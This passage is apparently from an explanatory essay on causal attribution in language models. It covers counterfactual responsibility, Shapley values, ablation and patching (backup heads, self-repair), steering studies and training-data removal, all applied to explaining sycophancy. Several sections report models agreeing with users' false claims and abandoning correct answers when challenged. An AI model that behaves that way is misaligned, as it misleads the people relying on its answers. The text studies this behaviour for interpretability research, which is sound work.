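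Although the rule treats the urns identically, participants gave the draw from the 50% urn an average rating of 6.52 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn. The correlation between each draw and winning explains why the 50% urn was rated highest. In most rounds, the 95% urn yields a colored ball and the 5% urn does not, so the result depends on the 50% urn. If we imagine rounds according to these probabilities alone, success at the 50% urn has a correlation of 0.91 with winning, compared with 0.22 for each of the others.

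In another experiment, the player drew from four urns, needed three colored balls and got four. No single draw was necessary, so the formula of Icard and colleagues predicts higher ratings for the more likely draws. The 37 participants instead gave higher ratings to the less likely draws (6.45 against 5.35), as the correlation account predicts. The sample is small, but the result gives some reason to doubt a general rule that people discount abnormal factors whenever the outcome is overdetermined.

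The user's confident wording, a line in the system prompt and a fine-tuned habit could all contribute to a sycophantic reply, much as the urns contributed to the outcome. In a hypothetical case, half of users sound confident, one service in twenty has the line, and nineteen models in twenty have the habit. If people judge these factors as they judge urns, they will name the user's confidence as the cause, even though each factor contributed equally. Someone who works only with services that have the line may choose differently.

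People can also select a group of factors as a cause. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, in *Plural causes* (2026), used the three-urn game with 356 people and asked about pairs of draws as well as single ones. Participants rated the 5% and 95% urns about equally when judging them singly, but they rated the pair of 50% and 95% urns as more of a cause than the pair of 50% and 5% urns. Adding or averaging the single-urn ratings would not produce this difference. Participants seem to have judged each pair as a unit, and they preferred the pair that usually wins the game.

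In a second experiment, 311 people judged a game with four urns, two for each of two colors, in which a player won by drawing two balls of the same color. In one round, the player drew a colored ball from every urn, which was enough to win twice. Participants gave an average rating of 7.02 to same-color pairs and 4.90 to mixed pairs. Halpern's modified definition instead counts a mixed pair as a cause, because removing one ball of each color loses the game, but not a same-color pair, because the other pair still wins. The participants preferred a set of factors that was enough for the outcome to a set whose removal would have prevented it. An engineer who wants to stop a behavior needs to know which sets would prevent it if removed, so the explanation that people find most natural can be a poor guide to fixing the model.

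Participants in all these experiments knew the rules of the game or story. Researchers studying a language model generally have to discover the rules first, and their impression of which factor matters most may reflect how common each factor is in the models they have seen.

### The comparison behind a question

Germund Hesslow argued in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) that an explanation accounts for a difference between the case at hand and another case, which the person asking usually leaves unstated. A factor both cases share cannot explain why they differ, so the choice of comparison determines which causes can serve as answers. The philosopher Schweder also argues that selection depends on context, because the beliefs and presuppositions of the people asking and answering fix a reference class. In her view, the answer contains an implicit claim about what would otherwise have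 happened.

Suppose a company's new model agrees with 55% of users' false claims, up from 40% for its predecessor. Both models had the same pretraining and SFT, but the company trained the new one with an extra reward for replies that users like.

- "Why this model and not its predecessor?" The extra reward is the answer, because nothing else changed.
- "Why do language models do this at all?" The extra reward is no answer, since the predecessor did it too. If the comparison is with software that never learned from people, such as a calculator, the answer may be pretraining on text in which people agree with each other, or training on human judgments.
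- "Why did it agree with this user and not with that one?" The answer may be that this user asserted the claim and the other asked about it, a difference that had a large effect in the experiments of Dubois and colleagues.

All three answers can be correct. A researcher who blames pretraining and an engineer who blames the reward may agree on the facts. They would disagree if the engineer argued that pretraining cannot be a cause of sycophancy because both models had it. The comparison with the predecessor rules out pretraining only as an explanation for the difference between the two models, and it leaves the predecessor's 40% unexplained.

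A shared factor can even be necessary for the difference. The formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that an extra reward for agreement has no effect on a model that never agrees. Both of this company's models inherited some tendency to agree, which allowed the reward to make a difference.

### What training fails to remove

Omissions can be causes too. Suppose a model tends to agree with users after SFT, and preference training does not change this tendency. Someone may say that the finished model is sycophantic because preference training did not remove the tendency. The but-for test supports this claim if penalizing agreement during preference training would have removed it.

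Too many omissions pass the same test. When a gardener goes away and the flowers die, the flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had, but nobody calls her failure to water them a cause. The usual solution is Hart and Honoré's appeal to what is normal. Watering the flowers was the gardener's job, so the gardener's absence departs from what people had a right to expect.

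By the same reasoning, whether preference training's failure to prevent flattery counts as a cause depends on what the training was for. If developers included examples meant to stop the model from flattering users, it is natural to count the failure of those examples among the causes. If they used preference training only to improve the model's code, its failure to prevent flattery is closer to the Queen's failure to water the flowers.

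Removing a training stage cannot test the claim that a habit persisted because the stage failed to correct it. The stage had no effect on the habit, so removing it changes nothing. Testing the claim requires comparing the stage with a version that includes a remedy. If the remedy works, the habit persisted partly because the remedy was missing. If either of two remedies would have been enough, the habit could persist only because both were missing, so the two omissions are joint causes even though the remedies would have been redundant.

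### The degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replaced the yes-or-no verdict on causes with a number. Let k be the smallest number of changes to other factors that would make the outcome depend on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

or 0 if the factor is not a cause at all. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, because the result already depends on every one of them. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

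In the three-factor example, one other factor must be removed before the agreement depends on the user's wording, so k is 1 and the wording has a responsibility of 1/2. The prompt line and the fine-tuned habit also have 1/2 each, for a total of 1.5. Two joint causes have 1 each, for a total of 2. Schaffer's roof rests on ten columns when five would be enough, so each column has 1/6 and the total is about 1.67. The numbers measure how close each factor came to being necessary, and they need not add up to 1.

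People's judgments follow a similar pattern. Quillien and Lucas report that Lagnado and colleagues (2013) explained how people rated members of a team by combining how close a member came to being necessary for the result with how likely it had seemed beforehand that the team would need that member. Quillien and Lucas's correlation account fits the same ratings slightly better.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the average responsibility over the situations that a person considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

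The same averaging is useful when researchers know a rate but not the cause of each reply. In the earlier example, two cues push a model toward a wrong answer. Each cue has a responsibility of 1/2 on questions where either is enough, and 1 on questions where both are needed. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two types of question, each cue's average responsibility is 3/4.

### The Shapley value

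To get shares that add up to the whole, researchers often turn to a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Imagine adding the factors one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of these credits over every possible order. In symbols, factor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

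where n is the number of factors, v(S) is the outcome when only the factors in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S arrive before i.

Three factors can be added in six orders. If any two are enough to produce agreement, the second one added gets full credit in each order. Each factor is second in two of the six orders, so its average share of the credit is 1/3.

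Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total; interchangeable factors get equal shares; a factor that never changes anything gets nothing; and a factor's share of two outcomes added together is the sum of its shares of each.

The guarantee of a fixed total has a price, which two invented sets of results make clear. Each row gives the percentage of replies that are sycophantic:

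| | Neither factor | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Redundant causes | 5 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

With joint causes, removing either factor from the full set lowers the rate from 65% to 5%, a cut of 92%. With redundant causes, removing either one changes nothing. For the Shapley value, there are two orders to average. A joint cause adds 0 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second. A redundant cause adds 60 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. The average is 30 points in both cases:

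| Measure, for each factor | Joint causes | Redundant causes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when it is removed from the full set | 60 points | 0 points |
| Rise when it is added alone | 0 points | 60 points |
| Responsibility for a reply that the factors produced | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 30 points | 30 points |

Two factors that each added 30 points (5 with neither, 35 with either alone and 65 with both) would also have Shapley values of 30. Anyone who sees only these values cannot tell whether removing one factor would eliminate almost all of the sycophancy, about half of it or none.

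Percentages from removal tests preserve that information, but they need not add up to 100%. If two teams each test one of the joint causes, both can correctly report that their factor accounts for 92% of sycophantic replies, for a total of about 185%. For the redundant causes, both would report 0%. Medicine has real cases of joint causes, such as phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that damages the brain only in children who have certain gene variants and eat a normal amount of the amino acid phenylalanine. A special diet prevents most of the damage, and so would different genes, so nearly all of the damage is due to each factor.

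### Whether shares mean anything

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when causes interact, there is no fact about how much each one contributed. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count each person's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volume of mortar and of brick. Lewontin was criticizing attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment by analyzing variance, the spread of a trait across a population.

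Such an analysis gives answers that hold only for the population studied. For the joint causes in the table, the answer depends on how common the second factor is, even though the mechanism stays the same. If every conversation contains the second factor, the rate is 65% with the first factor and 5% without it, so the first factor accounts for all of the difference between conversations. If no conversation contains the second factor, the first factor accounts for none of the difference.

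The philosopher Elliott Sober discussed how to divide responsibility among causes in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, we can calculate the acceleration each would produce alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. We can't do this for a corn plant's genes and soil, because a plant with no genes or no environment has no height. We can still ask whether changing the seed or the fertilizer would make a bigger difference, but this compares different plants rather than dividing one plant's height between its causes.

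When two causes of sycophancy are joint, neither raises the rate without the other, so the figure of 30 points doesn't match the effect of adding or removing either one. When the causes are redundant, the figure is half of the effect each can have alone. Only additive causes have an effect that would match the figure every time researchers added or removed one of them.

Defenders of the Shapley value can accept all of this and still use it, because a rule for dividing responsibility does not have to measure physical contribution. Two flatmates who share a taxi may split the fare equally without believing that each caused half of the journey. If two teams each introduced one of the joint causes, and neither could have known about the other, their roles are interchangeable, and it is hard to justify assigning either team more than half of the blame. The same is true of redundant causes. An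 equal split is therefore reasonable in both cases, provided that everyone accepts Shapley's conditions as fair.

The value is much less reliable as a guide to effort. A manager who reads "30 points each" may expect either repair to remove about half of the problem. With joint causes, the cheaper repair removes all 60 points, and the other is a waste of money. With redundant causes, the first repair achieves nothing until someone makes the second. The 30-point forecast is correct only on average, when the manager does not know which repair will come first.

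Training also happens in only one order, whereas the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. If the two factors are SFT and then preference training, comparing successive checkpoints would attribute all 60 points to preference training when the causes are joint and to SFT when they are redundant. The Shapley value would be 30 points for each factor in both cases.

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the factors. Suppose a habit from training, a line in the system prompt and the user's wording are each enough to raise the rate from 5% to 65%. Counted separately, each receives 20 of the 60 points. If the analyst combines the line and the wording into one factor called "the prompt", training's share rises to 30 points, although nothing about the model has changed.

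## Experiments that switch off parts of the network

To compute a Shapley value or a degree of responsibility, researchers need to know what would have happened without some of the factors. When the factors are training data, they may have to retrain the model to find out. Testing the components of a trained network is much easier, because researchers can switch off a component, rerun the same prompt and compare every internal value with the original run. Overdetermination and preemption should therefore be easier to detect inside a network than almost anywhere else.

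### How ablation and patching work

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on one token at a time. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns this total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds of one against the other.

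To ablate a head, researchers overwrite its output and measure how the logits change. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names. Resample ablation uses the head's output on some other text.

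Activation patching uses a more carefully chosen replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the Louvre prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with its saved Louvre value.
3. Record how far the logits have moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for the next component.

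If the answer changes, researchers conclude that the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Setting the same component's output to zero might have changed the answer for another reason, such as the loss of information that the text is in English.

Patching can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. If one prompt asks for Angela Merkel's country and the other for Joe Biden's, patching will miss components that represent only that the answer is a country. Similarly, a researcher who compares a question with and without "I think the answer is B" can find components that respond to the user's opinion, but will miss a component that makes the model equally agreeable in both runs, because swapping its values between the runs changes nothing.

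### Why single ablations miss redundant causes

When ablating a component weakens a behavior, researchers usually conclude that the component is necessary for it, and when nothing changes, they tend to leave the component out of the explanation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this practice relies on Lewis's account of causation and so has the same trouble with redundant causes. Two rocks rarely hit a bottle at the same moment, but the neurons in a layer all act at once, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. He points out that developers can often prune a network without much loss of performance, which suggests that redundancy is common.

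In Mueller's example, neurons A₁ and A₂ both feed a third neuron, B. Either one alone raises B almost as high as both together, because B's response levels off. Ablating only one of them therefore barely affects B, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. Mueller also supposes that A₁ responds to geography terms, A₂ responds to political terms, and B promotes the names of countries. The two neurons look interchangeable on questions that contain both kinds of term. More varied questions would reveal the difference, so he recommends using diverse data.

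The arithmetic is easy to follow with invented numbers. Let A₁ and A₂ be 1 when active and 0 when not, and let

B = σ(8(A₁ + A₂) − 4),

where σ is the logistic function. B is 0.02 with neither neuron active, 0.98 with one and 1.00 with both. Ablating one of the two active neurons lowers B by 0.02, while ablating both lowers it by 0.98.

Mueller argues that the components a search misses may not be a random sample, so missing even a few out of thousands could matter. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will keep missing the same kinds. This is a conjecture, since he doesn't identify any such kind, but it is a good reason not to treat the omissions as harmless noise.

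Another objection is that overdetermination is a puzzle about yes-or-no causes, whereas effects in a network come in degrees, so even a redundant neuron should have some measurable effect. Mueller agrees that degrees make partial causes easier to handle, but a small effect is still easy to miss, and researchers commonly discard every component whose effect falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, both neurons in the example would be discarded. Recording log-odds instead of answers, which helped when several cues pushed the model toward agreement, doesn't help much here, because B shrinks the difference before the signal reaches the output. The difference would show up in the total input to B, which falls from 12 to 4 when one neuron is switched off, but a researcher would already have to suspect B to look there.

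### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions between a clean prompt, on which the behavior occurs, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising, a removal test, puts a value from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behavior breaks. Denoising, an addition test, puts a value from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behavior comes back.

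The neurons above form an OR gate, because either is enough to activate B. If we replace the 4 in the formula with 12, B needs both, and the same neurons form an AND gate. In an additive version, B is simply the average of A₁ and A₂. The changes in B are then:

| How B combines its inputs | Neither active | One active | Both active | Noising one | Denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 | +0.96 |
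| AND | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.96 | +0.02 |
| Additive | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Mueller endorses using both noising and denoising, because noising alone would miss the OR gate and denoising alone would miss the AND gate. He extends the idea to cases without a matched pair of prompts by ablating a component when it is active, injecting high activity when it is not, and keeping the component if either test has an effect. He also expects researchers will need to search over sets of components, because there are some combinations that neither test detects.

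A successful denoising test doesn't show that the restored component works without earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean value in a corrupted run is enough to bring back "Prize", even though the head is still corrupted. But that value was computed in a run where the head was working, so it already reflects the head's contribution. Noising each component separately would show that both are necessary.

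The same tests work on reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for examining these models. The library uses the reply that raters preferred as the clean input and the rejected reply as the corrupted one, and it applies noising by default. A researcher who uses only noising to look for the components behind a high score for agreement could miss a set of redundant components.

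### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers had found redundancy in real networks before Mueller wrote, when ablating components that seemed crucial had little effect. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across many such sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average. They traced the answer to three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name into the output.

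Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to supply the name. They selected the eight with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers, although only four closely resembled the originals. The model also performed well when they ablated any one MLP other than the first, but it failed when they ablated all eleven later MLPs together. This may reflect redundancy among the MLPs, though removing so many at once could also damage the network more generally.

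Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards having spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a model that had been through no dropout. They used a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each layer, they compared two measures:

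- The direct effect is what the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other components held at their original values.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. In the middle of the network, such changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

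In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) used ordinary text instead of special prompts and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training data. They counted as self-repair any part of a head's direct effect that was not lost when they ablated it. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated and predicted the correct token more confidently without the head.

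### Why backup heads are a case of preemption

The name movers supply the name when they are intact, and the backup heads mostly supply it only after the name movers are removed. The name movers therefore correspond to Suzy and the backups to Billy.

Rushing and Nanda suggest how this could happen without any parts that exist only as spares. An earlier component may write a signal into the residual stream that triggers name copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so and write a second signal that keeps later heads from copying it too. If researchers ablate that head, the second signal is missing, so a later head copies the name. In support, they report that the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, and start doing so in these sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they noticed no self-repair in heads that track the previous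 token or continue a repeated pattern, so the account does not fit all heads.

Mueller writes that in preemption, simple ablation finds the cause that produced the behavior and misses only the backup. This holds if the backup is weak enough. In the middle layers of Chinchilla, about 30% of the lost logit was not recovered, so an ablation could still detect the original layer. In GPT-2, where only 5% of the logit difference was lost, an ablation would nearly miss the name movers as well.

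Measuring a component's direct effect avoids this problem because it removes the component while holding the others at the values they actually had, as Halpern's modified definition allows. McGrath and colleagues point to Halpern's work as a way to decide whether to credit the original layer or the layers that compensate for it. But a direct effect excludes everything a component does through later components, so a head that affects the output only through other heads would seem to do nothing.

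### How much of the repair is real

Some self-repair involves no backup component. MLPs often reduce a logit that earlier components have raised. Suppose, as Rushing and Nanda do, that an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By their definition, the network has repaired 0.7x, but no other component has taken over the early component's work. The ablation correctly measures the early component's net contribution. This is not preemption, because there was no second cause to replace the first.

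This kind of counteraction seems to be widespread in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers' contributions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). When the researchers changed one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction accordingly. Ablating a layer in these models is therefore likely to remove some of the next layer's correction too. GPT-2 did not show this pattern across its layers, although Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that attributed even its backup heads' behavior partly to the loss of suppression elsewhere.

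Normalization can also look like repair. Before calculating the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. A head that predicts the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it makes the stream smaller, and the division then enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit of the correct token as

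Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component has changed what it does.

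Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though elsewhere they describe it as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is usually a smaller amount. The size of the distortion depends on the replacement value. Among the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model mattered most, normalization favored repair on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the normalization factor during the ablation.

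They also warn that ablation can create combinations of internal values that no text would produce, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment. The backup name movers are harder to explain this way, because Wang and colleagues replaced values with averages instead of zeros and identified particular heads that took over the task.

### AND, OR and additive structures in a real network

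Backup heads and the Hydra effect are examples of preemption. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. He thought that causes in networks would more often be additive, in which case ablating one cause at a time would reveal its effect.

Chen and colleagues have since looked for all three structures in GPT-2 small, using the two-names task and two other tasks. They searched for the connections between components that matter to each task, once with noising and once with denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. To check the labels on the names task, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's predictions shifted, repeating this 30 times for each component.

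The results matched the labels. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, whereas the AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. Additive structures contributed much more to the output than the others, as Mueller would have expected.

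These experiments show that OR structures exist in a trained language model, but they do not demonstrate overdetermination. A connection whose removal has little effect may have a duplicate that was also active or a backup that was idle, and Chen and colleagues describe their OR connections as linking backup paths. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether both connections were carrying the information in the intact run. GPT-2 small is also small by current standards. The proportions of the three types varied with the search method, as one method returned about equal numbers of each and another returned far more additive connections. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, additive ones are mislabeled.

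Redundancy also affects how far researchers can trust a published explanation of a network's behavior. A search by noising may keep only one connection from each OR structure, and which one it keeps can depend on chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated searches with 30 random seeds, the explanations varied, but adding denoising reduced the variation. Wang and colleagues also found that their account of GPT-2, which covered 26 heads including the backups, was incomplete. For some sets of heads, removing the same set from the whole model and from their 26-head version gave logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

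### Components associated with sycophancy

Research on sycophancy has relied heavily on steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a component's activity while the model writes its reply. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B give in when a user challenges their answers. They asked each model 817 factual questions and then challenged its answers with remarks such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" For each component, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the component's activity whether the model is giving in. Each probe also yields a direction in that activity, and the researchers steered the components against it.

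The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the models abandoned:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| MLPs, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

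Steering the attention heads worked best in both models. In Llama, however, steering along a random direction lowered the capitulation rate by 9 points, about a third of the 26.7-point drop from the probe direction, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. The effect varied across other question sets. In Gemma, the same method lowered capitulation from 52.0% to 44.4% on one set but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on another.

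The heads with the most accurate probes drew most of their information from the later part of the conversation, where the user objects and the model apologizes, so they plausibly pass the objection on to the second answer. In Gemma, MLP probes detected capitulation with up to 97.3% accuracy, but steering the MLPs did not reduce capitulation. Genadi and colleagues conclude that a component can represent a behavior without having much influence on it. Redundancy could also explain the result, because steering one copy of a signal would achieve little if other copies remained. Steering several MLP layers at once might have helped to decide between these explanations, but in Llama, steering four of them cut the accuracy of the first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering multiple layers often made the text incoherent.

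Genadi and colleagues also steered heads in groups, ranking them by probe accuracy and varying how many of the top heads they steered and how strongly. Steering a group can produce an effect that steering any single head would not, so this design is less likely to miss redundant heads than a series of single ablations. But the group result doesn't show how the heads combine. Capitulation could fall because each head contributes part of it, because the heads are redundant and the researchers steered enough of them, or because the group included one indispensable head. Testing single heads, pairs and the whole group separately would distinguish these cases.

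Steering is also a weaker guide to causes than ablation. Pushing a head's activity against the direction of capitulation may counteract influences from elsewhere as well as remove the head's own contribution. Steering the heads might therefore reduce capitulation even if they don't cause it. If they do cause it, they could have acquired that role in pretraining, SFT or preference training, and interventions on the finished network can't show which.

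The steering results do help separate behaviors that might otherwise be explained together. Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that earlier researchers had found to make models more truthful. Gemma's first and second answers became more accurate, but it capitulated about as often. Only about a third of the 32 heads most associated with capitulation were also among the top 32 for truthfulness. Knowing the answer and standing by it therefore seem to depend on partly different components.

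Vennemeyer and colleagues, who steered wrongful agreement and praise separately, also distinguish both from genuine agreement, in which the user is right. This matters for ablation because a head that contributes to all agreement would look like a sycophancy head if the users in the experiment were always wrong. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) accepts that agreement and praise are separable but treats open praise and subtler validation of the user as the same tendency, expressed more or less explicitly. Its argument for this is conceptual, and steering one while measuring the other could test it.

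*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes instead that sycophancy is built from directions for personality traits. One hypothesis is that it consists of flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness. The hypothesis predicts that adding the combined direction will make a model agree more often, especially with emotional statements, and that removing it will make the model more critical. Even if adding the combination worked, one trait might be responsible for the whole effect. To find out, researchers would need to add each trait alone and leave each one out of the combination.

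## Experiments that remove or change training data

Ablation can show that an attention head contributes to capitulation, but not which training data gave it that role. To find out, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model. In the ideal test, they train two models the same way, one on all the data and one without the suspected part, and compare their behavior.

This test takes a lot of computation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards. Training is also partly random, so two models trained on identical data still differ, and the effect of a single document is usually too small to detect against that variation.

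### The influence of a single document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, dealt with the randomness by averaging over many models. For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. They define the document's counterfactual memorization as

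mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x),

where accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. If we measure accuracy on some other text instead, the same subtraction gives the document's influence on that text. The 400 models are enough to score every document, so nobody has to train a new pair for each one. There are also methods that estimate influence from a single trained model, without retraining, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates are fragile in neural networks.

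In a collection of news articles, one unusual report printed in capital letters scored 0.65, while articles about new stock options that a website had produced from a template scored about 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with at least one near-duplicate, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model predicts a sentence perfectly if its training data include at least one copy, and otherwise gets it entirely wrong. The table gives the loss of accuracy that each method attributes to the removed text:

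| Copies in the data | Remove one copy from the full data | Score of one copy, using random quarters | Remove all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.004 | 1 |

When the training data contains two or more copies of a sentence, leaving out one has no effect. Training on random quarters of the data works better because a quarter sometimes leaves out all the other copies, and then the sentence depends on the copy being tested. The original Halpern-Pearl definition of causation similarly lets us suppose that a rival cause is absent. With k copies, the others are all left out with probability 0.75 to the power k − 1. With 20 copies, a random quarter almost always contains another one, so the score again falls nearly to zero.

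Zhang and colleagues wanted this result because they were trying to separate memorization of rare documents from common knowledge. But a low score can mislead anyone looking for the causes of a behavior. The hardest texts also scored low, so a low score can mean either that the model learned the same thing from many documents or that it never learned it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these cases by adding the two averages as well as subtracting them. The sum is high if models predict the text well with or without the document, and low if they predict it poorly either way.

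Most of the new articles tested were barely influenced by any single training document, even though the models were trained entirely on such documents. The highest influence scores came from near-copies. One training article had an influence of 0.38 on the same article at a slightly different web address. When two newspapers reported on the same turkey recall, the influence of one report on the other was only 0.04.

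### Deleting a text and its near-copies

Removing all the copies together would solve the problem, but it is hard to tell what counts as a copy, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

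The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The researchers picked a few of these at random, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of each one that the deletion had missed. Many memorized passages are the kind of text that people copy with small changes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same test on an open model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that many of the memorized documents were software licenses and other boilerplate.

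Liu and colleagues also tried broader deletions. In the broadest, they removed any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The retrained model then completed only about 1% of the passages. Most of these were patterns that a model can continue without having seen the passage, such as counting in Roman numerals, and a model trained on different data could often complete them too.

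40% of the completions still appeared after the exact copies were deleted. For nearly all of these, the near-duplicates were enough to produce the completion, so the exact copies were redundant. A researcher who had stopped after deleting the exact copies might have wrongly concluded that none of the 40% came from memorized text.

An experiment that added training data confirmed that a model can learn to reproduce a text from altered copies alone. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to have been in a model's training data, such as a post about tokenization, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. When random tokens replaced about half of the post's tokens in each version, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly. Other kinds of scrambling were less effective, and cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random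 tokens mostly failed.

Examples of a habit such as flattery are even harder to find than these passages, because they share no exact wording to search for. A developer could delete every conversation in which an assistant flatters a user and still leave thousands of gushing book reviews and letters of recommendation, any of which might teach a model much the same habit.

### Pretraining text about AI

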